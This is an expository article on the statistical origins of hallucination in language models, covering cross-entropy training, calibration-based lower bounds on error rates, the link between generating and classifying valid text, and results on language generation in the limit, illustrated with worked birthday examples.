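# The statistical origins of hallucination in language models

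## What the argument is about: language models, errors and plausible falsehoods

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. These models write fluently and are often right, but they also produce plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong date of birth or a journal article that nobody wrote. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations. The statistical explanation holds that a model which has learned to predict text well from a finite amount of text will hallucinate at or above a rate that can be calculated, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Many other explanations involve false or outdated training text or weaknesses in the models' design, but the statistical explanation depends on neither.

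The oldest part of the argument dates from 1953, when the statistician I. J. Good published a method, originally Alan Turing's, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be of a kind not yet recorded, such as a butterfly of a species missing from a collection. Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied the method to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which circulated in 2023 and appeared the next year at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. In September 2025 they released a preprint with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang that allowed for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know", which the earlier theorem had not covered, and that compared generating text with classifying it. The preprint also argued that most tests of language models reward guessing. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version online on 22 April 2026 as *Evaluating large language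 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a title that shifts the emphasis from why models hallucinate to how they are tested. The paper proposes test questions that include their scoring rules and adds an experiment on four commercial models. The statistical theorems remain, mostly in the Methods section. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

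### Predicting text

Kalai and Vempala define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x) and generates text by sampling from this distribution. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit the distribution to a huge corpus to produce a base model. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*. Developers then train the base model further, for instance on human preferences, in a stage called post-training. The lower bound on falsehoods applies to base models.

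Let p be the distribution from which the training texts come. Pretraining searches for the p̂ with the smallest cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = −Σₓ p(x) log p̂(x)

L is the average, over texts drawn from p, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each text. With natural logarithms, a text to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds a loss of 0.69, one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9, and one with probability zero makes the loss infinite. A model therefore lowers L by spreading its probability over the texts that people write, in proportion to how often they write them, and L reaches its minimum exactly when p̂ = p.

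The formula has no term for truth. Giving probability to false texts raises the model's cross-entropy only because probabilities sum to one, which leaves less for the true texts. The increase can be small. Suppose every text that p can produce is true, and a model gives a tenth of its probability to falsehoods and spreads the rest in proportion to p. Its cross-entropy is only 0.105 above the minimum. If it instead gave zero probability to even one of the texts that p can produce, its cross-entropy would be infinite.

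Nobody has access to p itself, so developers average the loss over the training texts. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) notes that this is the same as measuring cross-entropy against the distribution of the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, stresses that pretraining gives a model only positive examples of fluent language, with no statement marked true or false.

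Most accounts of language models describe them as predicting the next word, which sounds like a different and humbler task than modelling whole documents. Statistically it is the same task. The probability of any text w₁…wₙ factors into next-word probabilities:

p̂(w₁…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) · p̂(w₂ | w₁) · … · p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the charge for a document is the sum of the charges for its words, and a model that minimises the total for one minimises it for the other. (There is a technical exception. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that some sets of next-word probabilities let a text run on forever with positive probability, and these do not add up to a distribution over finite texts. The exception does no harm here, because Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of possible texts.)

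Kalai and Vempala point out that every distribution over documents, including one free of falsehoods, has an exact next-word form. This equivalence weakens a popular explanation of hallucination, which is that a model writing one word at a time begins a sentence that has no true ending and then has to end it somehow. They concede that the order of writing may matter for computational reasons, just as a printer can put out a book one word at a time, in order, though the author usually needed many drafts to write it.

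The difference is in how people use the probabilities. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is working well. But if a language model uses similar probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of the lunches it describes will be fictitious.

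### Hallucinations and other errors

In this argument, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model generates as if it were true. The definition does not require the model to intend or believe anything. Kalai and colleagues open with an example from November 2025, when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none of the chatbots responded that it did not know. All three had undergone post-training, so a theorem about base models applies to them only indirectly.

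Definitions of hallucination vary, and Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute by working with an abstract set of errors. They take a finite set X of plausible texts and divide it into two parts that do not overlap, the valid texts V and the errors E. A text with one or more falsehoods goes into E. An abstention such as "I don't know" goes into V. The error rate of a model is the probability that a text sampled from it lies in E:

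err = p̂(E), the sum of p̂(x) over all x in E

The assumption that the training data contain no errors then becomes p(E) = 0. The theorems hold wherever one draws the line between V and E, so borderline cases can go in either set. But this division treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date is as much an error as one with twenty. X excludes gibberish, but the main theorem still holds if one adds gibberish as a third class and counts it among the errors.

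Suppose, for example, that the only texts are birthday statements in one fixed wording, with 365 possible dates. Ten famous people account for half of all the statements people write, and 5,000,000 obscure people share the other half equally, so the true statement about any one obscure person has probability one in ten million. Leaving abstentions aside, V contains 5,000,010 statements, one for each person, and E contains the 364 wrong dates for each person, or 1,820,003,640 statements in all. If a model mentions each person with the same frequency as in p, and gives the right dates for the famous people and random dates for everyone else, its error rate is 49.9%.

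The argument concerns only some of the errors in E, and only some of what people call hallucination. E can include misspellings ("Greatings" is an example from Kalai and colleagues) as well as invented birthdays, but spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and base models rarely get it wrong. The framework covers both kinds of error and has to explain why their rates differ so much.

A model makes a second kind of error when it summarises or translates a document and adds something the document does not contain. Kalai and Vempala call this closed-domain hallucination and find no clear statistical reason why it must happen. If a program can check outputs against the source, it can discard the bad ones. They study open-domain hallucination, where there is no document to check against.

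Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and Vempala borrow the term "imitative falsehoods" for these, and the assumption p(E) = 0 rules them out. It also removes the distinction between factuality and honesty, where honesty means agreement with what the training data support. If the data are true and consistent, a false statement is neither factual nor honest. The assumption is unrealistic because real corpora contain many errors. But Kalai and Vempala expect those errors to push the rate up, so leaving them out should make a lower bound harder to establish.

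### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A language model can work out some facts it has never read. Kalai and Vempala call a fact systematic if it follows from rules that can be learned from other cases. Their example is 572 < 120523. Perhaps nobody had written that inequality down before, but anyone who has learned to compare numbers can confirm it. An arbitrary fact cannot be inferred from other facts. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from the birthdays of a million other strangers, and the same is true of what someone ate for lunch and where.

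OpenAI illustrates the point with pet photographs. A program trained on millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to label new ones reliably. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, the program would keep making errors however advanced it was, because nothing in a picture determines the date.

Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on the rest of the data as well as on the type of fact. If somebody eats the same lunch in the same place every day, their next lunch is predictable, so Kalai and Vempala don't count it as an arbitrary fact. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anybody's, but models seldom get it wrong because it appears in so many texts. The difficult arbitrary facts are those that the training data mention once or not at all.

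Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, and they note that many people would call a wrong sum an arithmetic error rather than a hallucination. Their claim is about what the data permit. A particular model may still be too crude to represent the rule, and models do get some systematic questions wrong.

### Three models that never err

Most language models give every string of words at least some probability, so they will produce a falsehood sooner or later. But if that probability were one in a billion, nobody would care, so Kalai and Vempala argue that the useful question is how often it happens. The answer isn't obvious, because there are models whose error rate is exactly zero.

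One of them, the reciting model, stores its training texts and outputs one at random. It never errs, because every training text is true, and it achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training data. But it cannot produce any new text from the same source. In the toy world, any training set with fewer than 5,000,010 statements leaves out somebody's birthday. The model gives the true statement of that birthday probability zero, so its cross-entropy with respect to p is infinite.

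Another model answers "I don't know" to everything. Vempala (2025) raised this case against his own result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint. He told the audience that a model which cannot distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate, then noted that this could not be true as stated, because a model that always abstains does not hallucinate. Such a model needs no training, but it is useless as a predictor because almost nothing people write consists of "I don't know".

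The last model matches the true distribution exactly (p̂ = p), so it puts no probability on E, and no model predicts text better. But it needs the right date for all 5,000,010 people, including those who never appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues describe it as the product of infinite error-free training data.

The claim that all language models hallucinate is therefore false. The claim to be proved covers only models that predict well and have learned from a finite sample. The first condition excludes the reciting model and the one that always abstains. The second makes the exact match impossible when many of the facts are arbitrary. The sample may be very large, free of errors and full of abstentions. "Predict well" here refers to a form of calibration, which is a much weaker requirement than low cross-entropy.

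## Why generalising to unseen text produces false statements

Most new sentences do not appear in a model's training data, so the model can predict them only by using learned patterns to assign probability to text outside that data. After training on many statements of the form "X's birthday is D", for example, a model assigns high probability to a date after "birthday is", even if the name before it never appeared with a date in the training data.

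Suppose the text so far is "Mara Quill's birthday is", and no training text gives her birthday. Every training sentence that begins with a name followed by "'s birthday is" continues with a date, so the model puts nearly all its probability on dates. Nothing in the data favours 9 May over 10 May for her, so each of the 365 dates gets about the same probability. When the model samples one, the resulting sentence is fluent but false about 364 times out of 365.

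Generalising also produces good text. "The lighthouse keeper sold her accordion to a dentist" may be a new sentence, but its grammar follows patterns shared by millions of others. The sum 4,817 + 2,366 = 7,183 may also be new, but the rule that fits the sums in the training data gives the right answer here too. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so the pattern determines only that a date comes next. Generalisation therefore goes wrong when a pattern determines the form of a statement but not whether it is true.

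A model has to be fairly good at producing well-formed text before generalising leads it to make false statements. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination was not a major problem for the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, because most of their output was gibberish.

### A million true statements

In the toy world of ten famous and 5,000,000 obscure people, suppose a model trains on 1,000,000 true birthday statements. About half are about the famous people, each of whom appears some 50,000 times. The other half million are about obscure people, roughly 4.5 million of whom never appear. We assume the model can still write the missing people's names and gives the right date for everyone who does appear.

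Two models that are otherwise identical can treat the unseen people differently. The spreading model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and it is wrong 99.7% of the time. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, no other way of choosing dates would lower this error rate. A model that wrote 1 January for everybody, for example, would be wrong just as often. The abstaining model writes "I don't know" and is never wrong.

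But the abstaining model predicts badly. When the next text gives the birthday of an unseen person, the date adds ln 365, or 5.9, to the spreading model's loss, while the abstaining model's loss is infinite. A model that put 99.9% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the remaining 0.1% over the dates would err about once in a thousand attempts, but its loss on the same date would be 12.8. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it favours the spreading model, even though that model makes a thousand times as many errors as the one that usually abstains.

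### How much of the new text is false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, generalise this comparison to every possible model. They define a model's innovation rate, p̂(U), as the probability it gives to U, the set of statements that were not in its training data. The reciting model, which only repeats its training data, has an innovation rate of zero. Abstaining does not raise the rate either, at least in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, where a text that makes no factual claim counts as already observed.

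The result needs two assumptions:

- **Sparsity:** at most K of the possible statements are true, and K is much smaller than the number of possible statements.
- **Regularity:** given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

Regularity refers to the probability that a statement is true, even though a birthday is a fixed fact. To define this probability, the framework treats the actual world as a random draw from many possible worlds. The training data rule out the worlds that conflict with them, and the probability is calculated over those that remain. In the toy example, the remaining worlds agree on the birthday of everyone in the training data and differ on everyone else's.

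Under these assumptions, for any γ between K/|U| and 1, the error rate satisfies

p̂(E) ≥ p̂(U) · (1 − K/(γ|U|))

with probability at least 1 − γ. Here |U| is the number of unseen statements. The proof is short. By regularity, each unseen statement has the same probability q of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is q|U|. That number cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. The model's probabilities depend only on the training data, and the data do not distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. So whichever unseen statements the model favours, on average only a fraction q of its innovation falls on true ones. Finally, Markov's inequality limits how far the true fraction can rise above its average: it reaches K/(γ|U|) or more with probability at most γ. The rest of the innovation is false.

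For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/365. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 10/365, so with probability at least 90%, at least 97% of the probability on unseen statements is on false ones. When this bound holds, a model that gives 40% of its probability to unseen statements has an error rate of at least 38.9%. Raising the confidence to 99% (γ = 0.01) lowers the guaranteed false share to about 73%. The error rate can never exceed the innovation rate, because all the training statements are true and every falsehood therefore lies in U.

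Neither the architecture nor the size of the training set appears in Das and Srivastava's bound. Kalai and Vempala's own bound under these two assumptions has an error term that grows with the number of training statements, and they need a further assumption to remove it. With that term, the bound becomes vacuous after a few hundred statements for facts as sparse as birthdays, so it left open whether enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound shows that it would not. More data can leave fewer facts unseen, but it does not make a model's statements about the remaining ones more likely to be true.

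A version of the bound with higher confidence uses an argument called "scatter or spike". If a model scatters its innovation over many unseen statements, most of it falls on falsehoods because truths are few. If it puts a spike of probability on one statement, that statement is probably false. One of the two always applies, and the error rate is at least p̂(U)/(K + 1) with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. In the toy world, the confidence is 99.7%, but K + 1 is about five million, so the guaranteed error rate is negligible and the version with γ is more useful.

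The bound does not assume that the model is calibrated, so it cannot show that the model generates any unseen text. The argument later adds calibration as a premise, which implies that the model must generate some.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1. In one experiment, the corpus consisted of seven-part records, with details such as a person's name, date of birth, degree and employer, sampled from a list of 10,000. Every new record that the models produced was false, so the share of false records equalled the innovation rate. They concede that this was to be expected from data with so little structure. In another experiment, they trained models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text was a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate.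 But texts failed for not reading like reviews, which makes the failures more like a trigram model's gibberish than like an invented birthday. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### Where the assumptions fail

Birthdays are not the only sparse facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that there are vastly more plausible citations than real ones. (They suggest leaving out trivial variants, such as a citation that adds an author's middle name, because these are neither clearly true nor clearly false.)

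Sparsity alone does not force errors, however. The sum of two three-digit numbers has one right answer and 1,798 wrong ones between 200 and 1,998. True sums are therefore rarer among the candidates than true birthdays, yet a model that has learned addition can write new sums indefinitely without a mistake. The regularity assumption fails here because the rule of addition makes one answer certain and the rest impossible.

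Regularity without sparsity gives a weaker result. If the statements were only about whether a stranger's birthday is in the first or second half of the year, about half of the unseen statements would be true. A model would still be wrong half the time on average, but the bound would be zero or negative for every γ up to 1/2.

Even birthdays are not quite regular. Once the training data include someone's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person are certainly false, while each date for an unseen person still has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a relaxed condition called r-regularity, which requires that no unseen statement be more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. In the toy world r is about 1.1. Das and Srivastava show that their bound still holds if rK replaces K, which weakens it only slightly here. A direct calculation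 still gives 97%, because the proof requires only that no unseen statement has more than a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Even if one date were twice as common as the average, the guarantee would fall only to 94.5%.

The bound can become negative, and therefore useless, when people have regular habits. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations of a meal and a place, and one woman has a tuna sandwich at Salumeria every day. The training data contain 200 of her lunches. A statement that she will have the same lunch next Tuesday is new but almost certainly true, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely as the average. With r = 1,000, the bound is negative. No valid proof could avoid this, because the bound covers every possible model, including one that writes only about this woman's future lunches, whose statements would all be new and almost always true.

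Kalai and Vempala do not count the lunches of people with predictable eating habits as arbitrary facts. They accept that a model may therefore hallucinate less if the world contains many such people, because it can learn their habits.

More commonly, a person is partly predictable. Suppose someone has the tuna sandwich on 60% of days and otherwise picks at random from the 999 other combinations. The bound is useless here too, since r is about 600, but the model still makes errors. A model that always writes "tuna sandwich at Salumeria" is wrong on 40% of days. A model that reproduces the person's habits exactly, and so writes it 60% of the time, describes those habits more accurately but is wrong on about 64% of days, because the lunch it picks at random often differs from the one the person picked.

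Part of the proof still applies when facts are partly predictable. If no unseen statement has more than a 60% chance of being true, then on average at least 40% of the unseen statements a model produces are false. Partial predictability lowers the false share by an amount that depends on how well the training data predict each fact. Nobody has measured this for the full range of things people ask language models about. The 97% figure therefore applies to facts like birthdays, not to everything new a model writes.

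Another limit is that the framework defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the distribution from which the training texts come. In Das and Srivastava's example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as an error. This definition works in the toy world, where every true birthday has some chance of appearing, but it works badly for open-ended writing. The theorem also leaves out prompts. Das and Srivastava expect its conclusions to hold at least as strongly in more realistic settings, but they do not prove this.

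### Validity and breadth

The reciting and abstaining models avoid errors by leaving out true statements. Any error-free model in the toy world must do the same, because to include the true birthday of every unseen person, a model must give some probability to all 365 dates for each of them, 364 of which are false. Theorists call this a conflict between validity, which means producing only valid text, and breadth, which means being able to produce the full range of valid text.

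The conflict also appears in a setting without probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. Both have a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary secretly picks one language as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its strings are right. The algorithm succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, every string it produces belongs to the target.

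In the 1960s, Mark Gold studied a version of the game in which the algorithm has to name the target, and he proved that this is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new strings from the target is possible for every countable list.

Their example of the difference uses arithmetic progressions. Suppose each language is a set of evenly spaced integers that runs upwards forever and may also run downwards forever. If the adversary shows 7 and 10, the target must also contain 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the algorithm can safely produce these without determining whether the target contains 4 or whether the true spacing is 1. Naming the target is much harder. If the adversary has shown every integer from −5 to 100, the target might be all integers from −5 up, or all integers. The adversary can wait until the algorithm names a set with a lowest member, then reveal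 a number below it, and repeat this forever.

Not every list has such a safe set, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm uses what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the strings shown so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language is therefore a subset of the one before. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier language that does not contain the whole target lacks one of its strings, and the adversary must eventually reveal that string. From then on, every critical language further down the list is a subset of the target. The algorithm produces strings from the last critical language it has reached, so its strings are valid even though it never identifies the target. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) identifies the same point as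 the main ingredient of the proof.

This result is consistent with the birthday example, where no model can reliably write new truths, because the theorem requires a countable list of candidate languages. In an infinite population, each candidate language assigns a birthday to every person. If the dates follow a rule from some countable list, however complicated the rule, the algorithm will eventually write only true birthdays. If any assignment is possible, the assignments are uncountable and the theorem does not apply. When dates are drawn at random, a statement about an unseen person is right once in 365 times on average, however long the algorithm runs. Countability here plays a role similar to that of a learnable rule in Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts.

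Even when the algorithm succeeds, it sacrifices breadth for validity. Early on, it may produce strings from a language that is too large, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan liken to hallucination. Later, it may generate from smaller and smaller subsets of the target. They compare this to newcomers learning a community's dialect, who are too adventurous at first and become more conservative over the years. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also describe a trade-off that the general-purpose algorithm has to make. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every algorithm has to make it.

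In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the adversary's sequence with random samples from the target and treated the trained model as a distribution over strings. They required validity, meaning that the model gives no probability to strings outside the target, and breadth, meaning that it gives some probability to every unseen string in the target. A model without breadth suffers from mode collapse, a term from image generation for a model whose outputs lack variety. They proved that if no algorithm can name the target in Gold's game, which is the case for most lists of interest, then no algorithm in a large class can achieve both properties, even with unlimited samples.

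The class contains every model for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. All models that write one token at a time belong to it. The proof needs this condition because it checks candidate languages against the model's possible outputs. If a model achieved both validity and breadth, its possible outputs would be exactly the strings of the target. One could then compare each candidate with the model on more and more strings and choose the first candidate on the list that still agreed. This procedure would eventually identify the target, which is impossible. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, later work has shown that for some lists no generator can achieve both validity and breadth, whether or not it meets the condition.

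A weaker form of breadth allows a model to miss any finite number of valid strings. Combining even this with validity is impossible for models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Validity alone is easier to achieve, because the probability of failure falls exponentially as the number of samples grows, at a rate that depends on the unknown distribution.

Under these strict definitions, a model fails the validity test if it gives any probability to an invalid string. Most language models do, even if they would rarely produce one. The theorem establishes that perfect validity and perfect breadth cannot be achieved together, but it does not establish how many errors come with a given amount of breadth.

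### Tolerating some errors

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game make errors forever, provided that in the long run it errs on at most a fraction β of the steps. This doesn't improve validity for countable collections of languages, because an algorithm can already stop making errors altogether. Their results therefore concern uncountable collections, which are too large to list.

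One example uses an endlessly branching tree. Each branching point holds a block of strings, with one string at the first level, two at the second, three at the third, and so on. A language consists of all the blocks along one infinite path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals one string of a block, the algorithm can safely output the others. When the adversary has used up the block, the algorithm has to guess which way the path goes next, and the adversary can always send it the other way. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its errors will eventually stop. But the blocks keep getting longer, so an algorithm can make errors increasingly rarely. After a million steps it has made at most about 1,400, or 0.14%, and the rate tends to zero.

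Panigrahi and colleagues find that for any β above zero, some collection allows an error rate of β but no lower. In the extreme case, the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, an adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a correct number by always revealing a number larger than any that either side has produced so far.

Tolerating more errors does not always let an algorithm cover more of the target. Panigrahi and colleagues measure breadth as the fraction of the target that the algorithm eventually produces. Earlier work had shown that, for countable collections, an algorithm can always reach a breadth of 1/2 and eventually stop making errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it may not repeat the adversary's strings and the adversary can use up the other half. But for some uncountable collections, an algorithm can stop making errors only by covering a vanishing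 fraction of the target, and no amount of error tolerance raises that fraction.

These rates are hard to apply to an actual language model. They describe behaviour after infinitely many steps, against an adversary who picks the worst order of examples, and the collections in the proofs were constructed to separate one rate from another. Training text does not come from an adversary, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not dispute that developers should use the statistical regularities of language where they exist. Their model also assumes that the algorithm has the list of candidates and can check whether a given string belongs to any of them. The results do show that a low error rate alone is weak evidence that a model has learned much, since a model can achieve it by producing very little of what is true.

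All the impossibility results above assume that the algorithm sees only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. They take this as a reason to expect that human feedback after pretraining will help. How much it helps again depends on the kind of fact. A few labelled errors may be enough to correct a wrong rule for addition, but learning that Mara Quill was not born on 9 May still leaves 364 possible dates.

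## Why generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying it

A program trained on texts labelled valid or invalid can learn to tell them apart. Computer scientists call this task binary classification and have studied for decades why programs fail at it. A base model is trained without these labels, and it generates text instead of classifying it. Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks by turning a base model's probabilities into a classifier. They prove that if this classifier often fails and the model is calibrated, the model must generate errors at least roughly twice as often as the classifier fails. This kind of proof, which uses the difficulty of one problem to show that another is difficult, is called a reduction.

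### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues mix valid texts and errors in equal parts, as if by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the example is a text drawn from the training distribution p, which is always valid because p(E) = 0. On tails, it is a random member of E, with every error equally likely. If |E| is the number of errors, the mix gives each text the probability

D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is in V

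D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is in E

The Is-It-Valid problem is to label texts from this mix as valid or as errors. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that a classifier gets the label wrong. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a rate of 1/2.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. Multiplying its next-word probabilities gives p̂(x), the probability it assigns to the whole text x. The classifier labels x "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability of getting any particular error when drawing uniformly at random from E.

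The model does not run this test when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues write that any language model implicitly answers whether each candidate is valid, but the proof requires only that someone could read the model's probabilities and compare them with the threshold.

### The theorem and its proof

For any training distribution with p(E) = 0 and any model p̂,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

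where A is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|. The middle term is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right. The last term, the miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model writes texts in A and how often the training distribution produces them. Pretraining tends to keep it small.

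The proof divides the texts into a set A above the threshold and a set B at or below it. The classifier's only possible mistakes are accepting errors in A and rejecting valid texts in B.

Each error in A adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. But it is in A because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate. Summing over all such errors gives

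p̂(A ∩ E) ≥ 2 · D(A ∩ E)

The valid texts in B need a longer argument. All of p's probability lies on valid texts, so the classifier's failures in B have total weight p(B)/2 in the mix, and twice that is p(B). The model must give B nearly as much probability as p does. Since A and B together contain every text, the gap between p̂ and p is the same size on B as on A, so p̂(B) is at least p(B) − δ. Very little of this can fall on valid texts. There are at most |V| of them in B and the model gives each one at most 1/|E|, which makes at most |V|/|E| in total. The remainder must fall on errors:

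p̂(B ∩ E) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

For arbitrary facts, the second inequality usually matters more. The training distribution often produces true statements to which the model assigns a low individual probability, such as a stranger's birthday. A calibrated model must write unlikely statements just as often. There are too few true ones to account for all that probability, so most of it goes to false ones. The proof subtracts δ to allow for a model that writes unlikely statements too rarely. If a model writes them too often, its error rate is even higher.

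In a commentary on OpenAI's post about the preprint, Russ Abbott objects that the post seems to confuse generating fluent language with generating valid statements. This is a fair criticism of loose summaries, but it does not apply to the theorem. X contains only plausible texts, so the theorem assumes the output is fluent and bounds the share of it that is false.

### Birthday questions

People usually ask chatbots questions, so Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to prompts. A prompt c comes from a distribution μ, and each prompt has its own valid responses V_c and errors E_c. On heads, the mix now contains a prompt with a response from the training distribution. On tails, it contains a prompt from μ with a random member of E_c. The threshold becomes 1/min|E_c|, where the minimum is over all prompts, and the theorem becomes

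err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The proof with prompts is the same, except that it weights each text's contribution by how often its prompt occurs. The version without prompts is the special case in which the only prompt is empty. Adding prompts requires assuming that the training data contain dialogues with the same mix of prompts that users send. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic, but they expect error rates to be higher when it fails.

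Suppose every prompt in the toy world asks for one person's birthday, and each person comes up as often as they do in p. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The model has trained on a million statements. Half of all questions are about obscure people, and each obscure person has a 90.5% chance of being missing from the training statements, so people who never appear there account for 0.4524 of the questions.

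The spreading model gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of these dates, including the right one. It therefore fails whenever the coin lands heads and the question is about an unseen person, which happens with probability 0.4524/2 = 0.2262, and it makes no other mistakes. The set A contains only the right dates of people in the training data. The model and the training distribution both give A a probability of 0.5476, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 0.4524 − 2/364 = 0.447, and its actual error rate is 0.4524 × 364/365 = 0.451.

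The table compares this model with three others: the abstaining model, one that answers "1 January" for every unseen person, and one that matches the true distribution exactly.

| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | 0.2262 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.451 |
| Abstaining | 0.2262 | 0.4524 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always 1 January | 0.2262 | 0.4512 | −0.004 | 0.451 |
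| Exact match | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |

The abstaining model classifies no better than the spreading model, yet it never errs. It can avoid errors because it is miscalibrated. It assigns all its probability to responses above the threshold, while the training distribution assigns them a total of only 0.5476. This explains how a model can be unable to tell valid from invalid text and still not hallucinate, a puzzle Vempala raised in his talk.

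The "1 January" model has almost the same bound as the abstaining model, but it is wrong about nearly every unseen person. A negative bound therefore doesn't show whether a model errs. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer, twice the misclassification rate and δ rise by nearly the same amount and cancel in the bound. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that calibration alone does not deal with errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. The theorem indeed guarantees nothing about a model with large, confident mistakes of this kind unless pretraining has brought δ down, for instance by making the model less confident where it is often wrong.

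Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against three models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. The models are the exact match, the abstaining model and a model that picks evenly from all valid texts. The last model makes no errors or misclassifications and has a δ of zero, although it mentions obscure people as often as famous ones. A δ of zero is thus a much weaker property than matching the training distribution. Such a model can't be built in practice because that would require knowing every valid text.

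### The model's own probabilities and a separate checker

In the theorem, err_iiv is the error rate of one particular classifier, which labels text by whether the model's own probability for it is above a single threshold. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) accurately describes the result as a bound based on an "induced classifier". The theorem does not limit how well a separately trained checker can catch the model's errors, since that checker might have other data, a different design or access to a calculator.

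For the birthdays of unseen people, however, a checker with the same training data would fail just as often. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the 365 possible dates for each person. Nothing in the data favours one date over another, so on average it wrongly accepts a fraction a of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − a of the correct dates. Errors and correct dates are equally common in the mix, so the checker is wrong half the time whatever a is. This is why three very different models in the table have the same misclassification rate. Adding labelled errors to the training data would hardly help, since each one rules out only one date for one person.

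*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for several findings that models check outputs better than they produce them. For facts, the gap resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. For computations, it arises because a checker can use the rules the answer must follow, and for many problems, such as finding a route through a network, checking a solution seems to take far less work than finding one. The paper also cites a result from statistical learning theory that learning a boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of the data. These findings are consistent with generation being at least as hard as classification.

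In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then graded their own solutions step by step, while human annotators judged the same steps. On all but a few problems, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The comparison favours checking, though, because a checker that rejected every step would also beat the solver wherever most steps of a solution are wrong.

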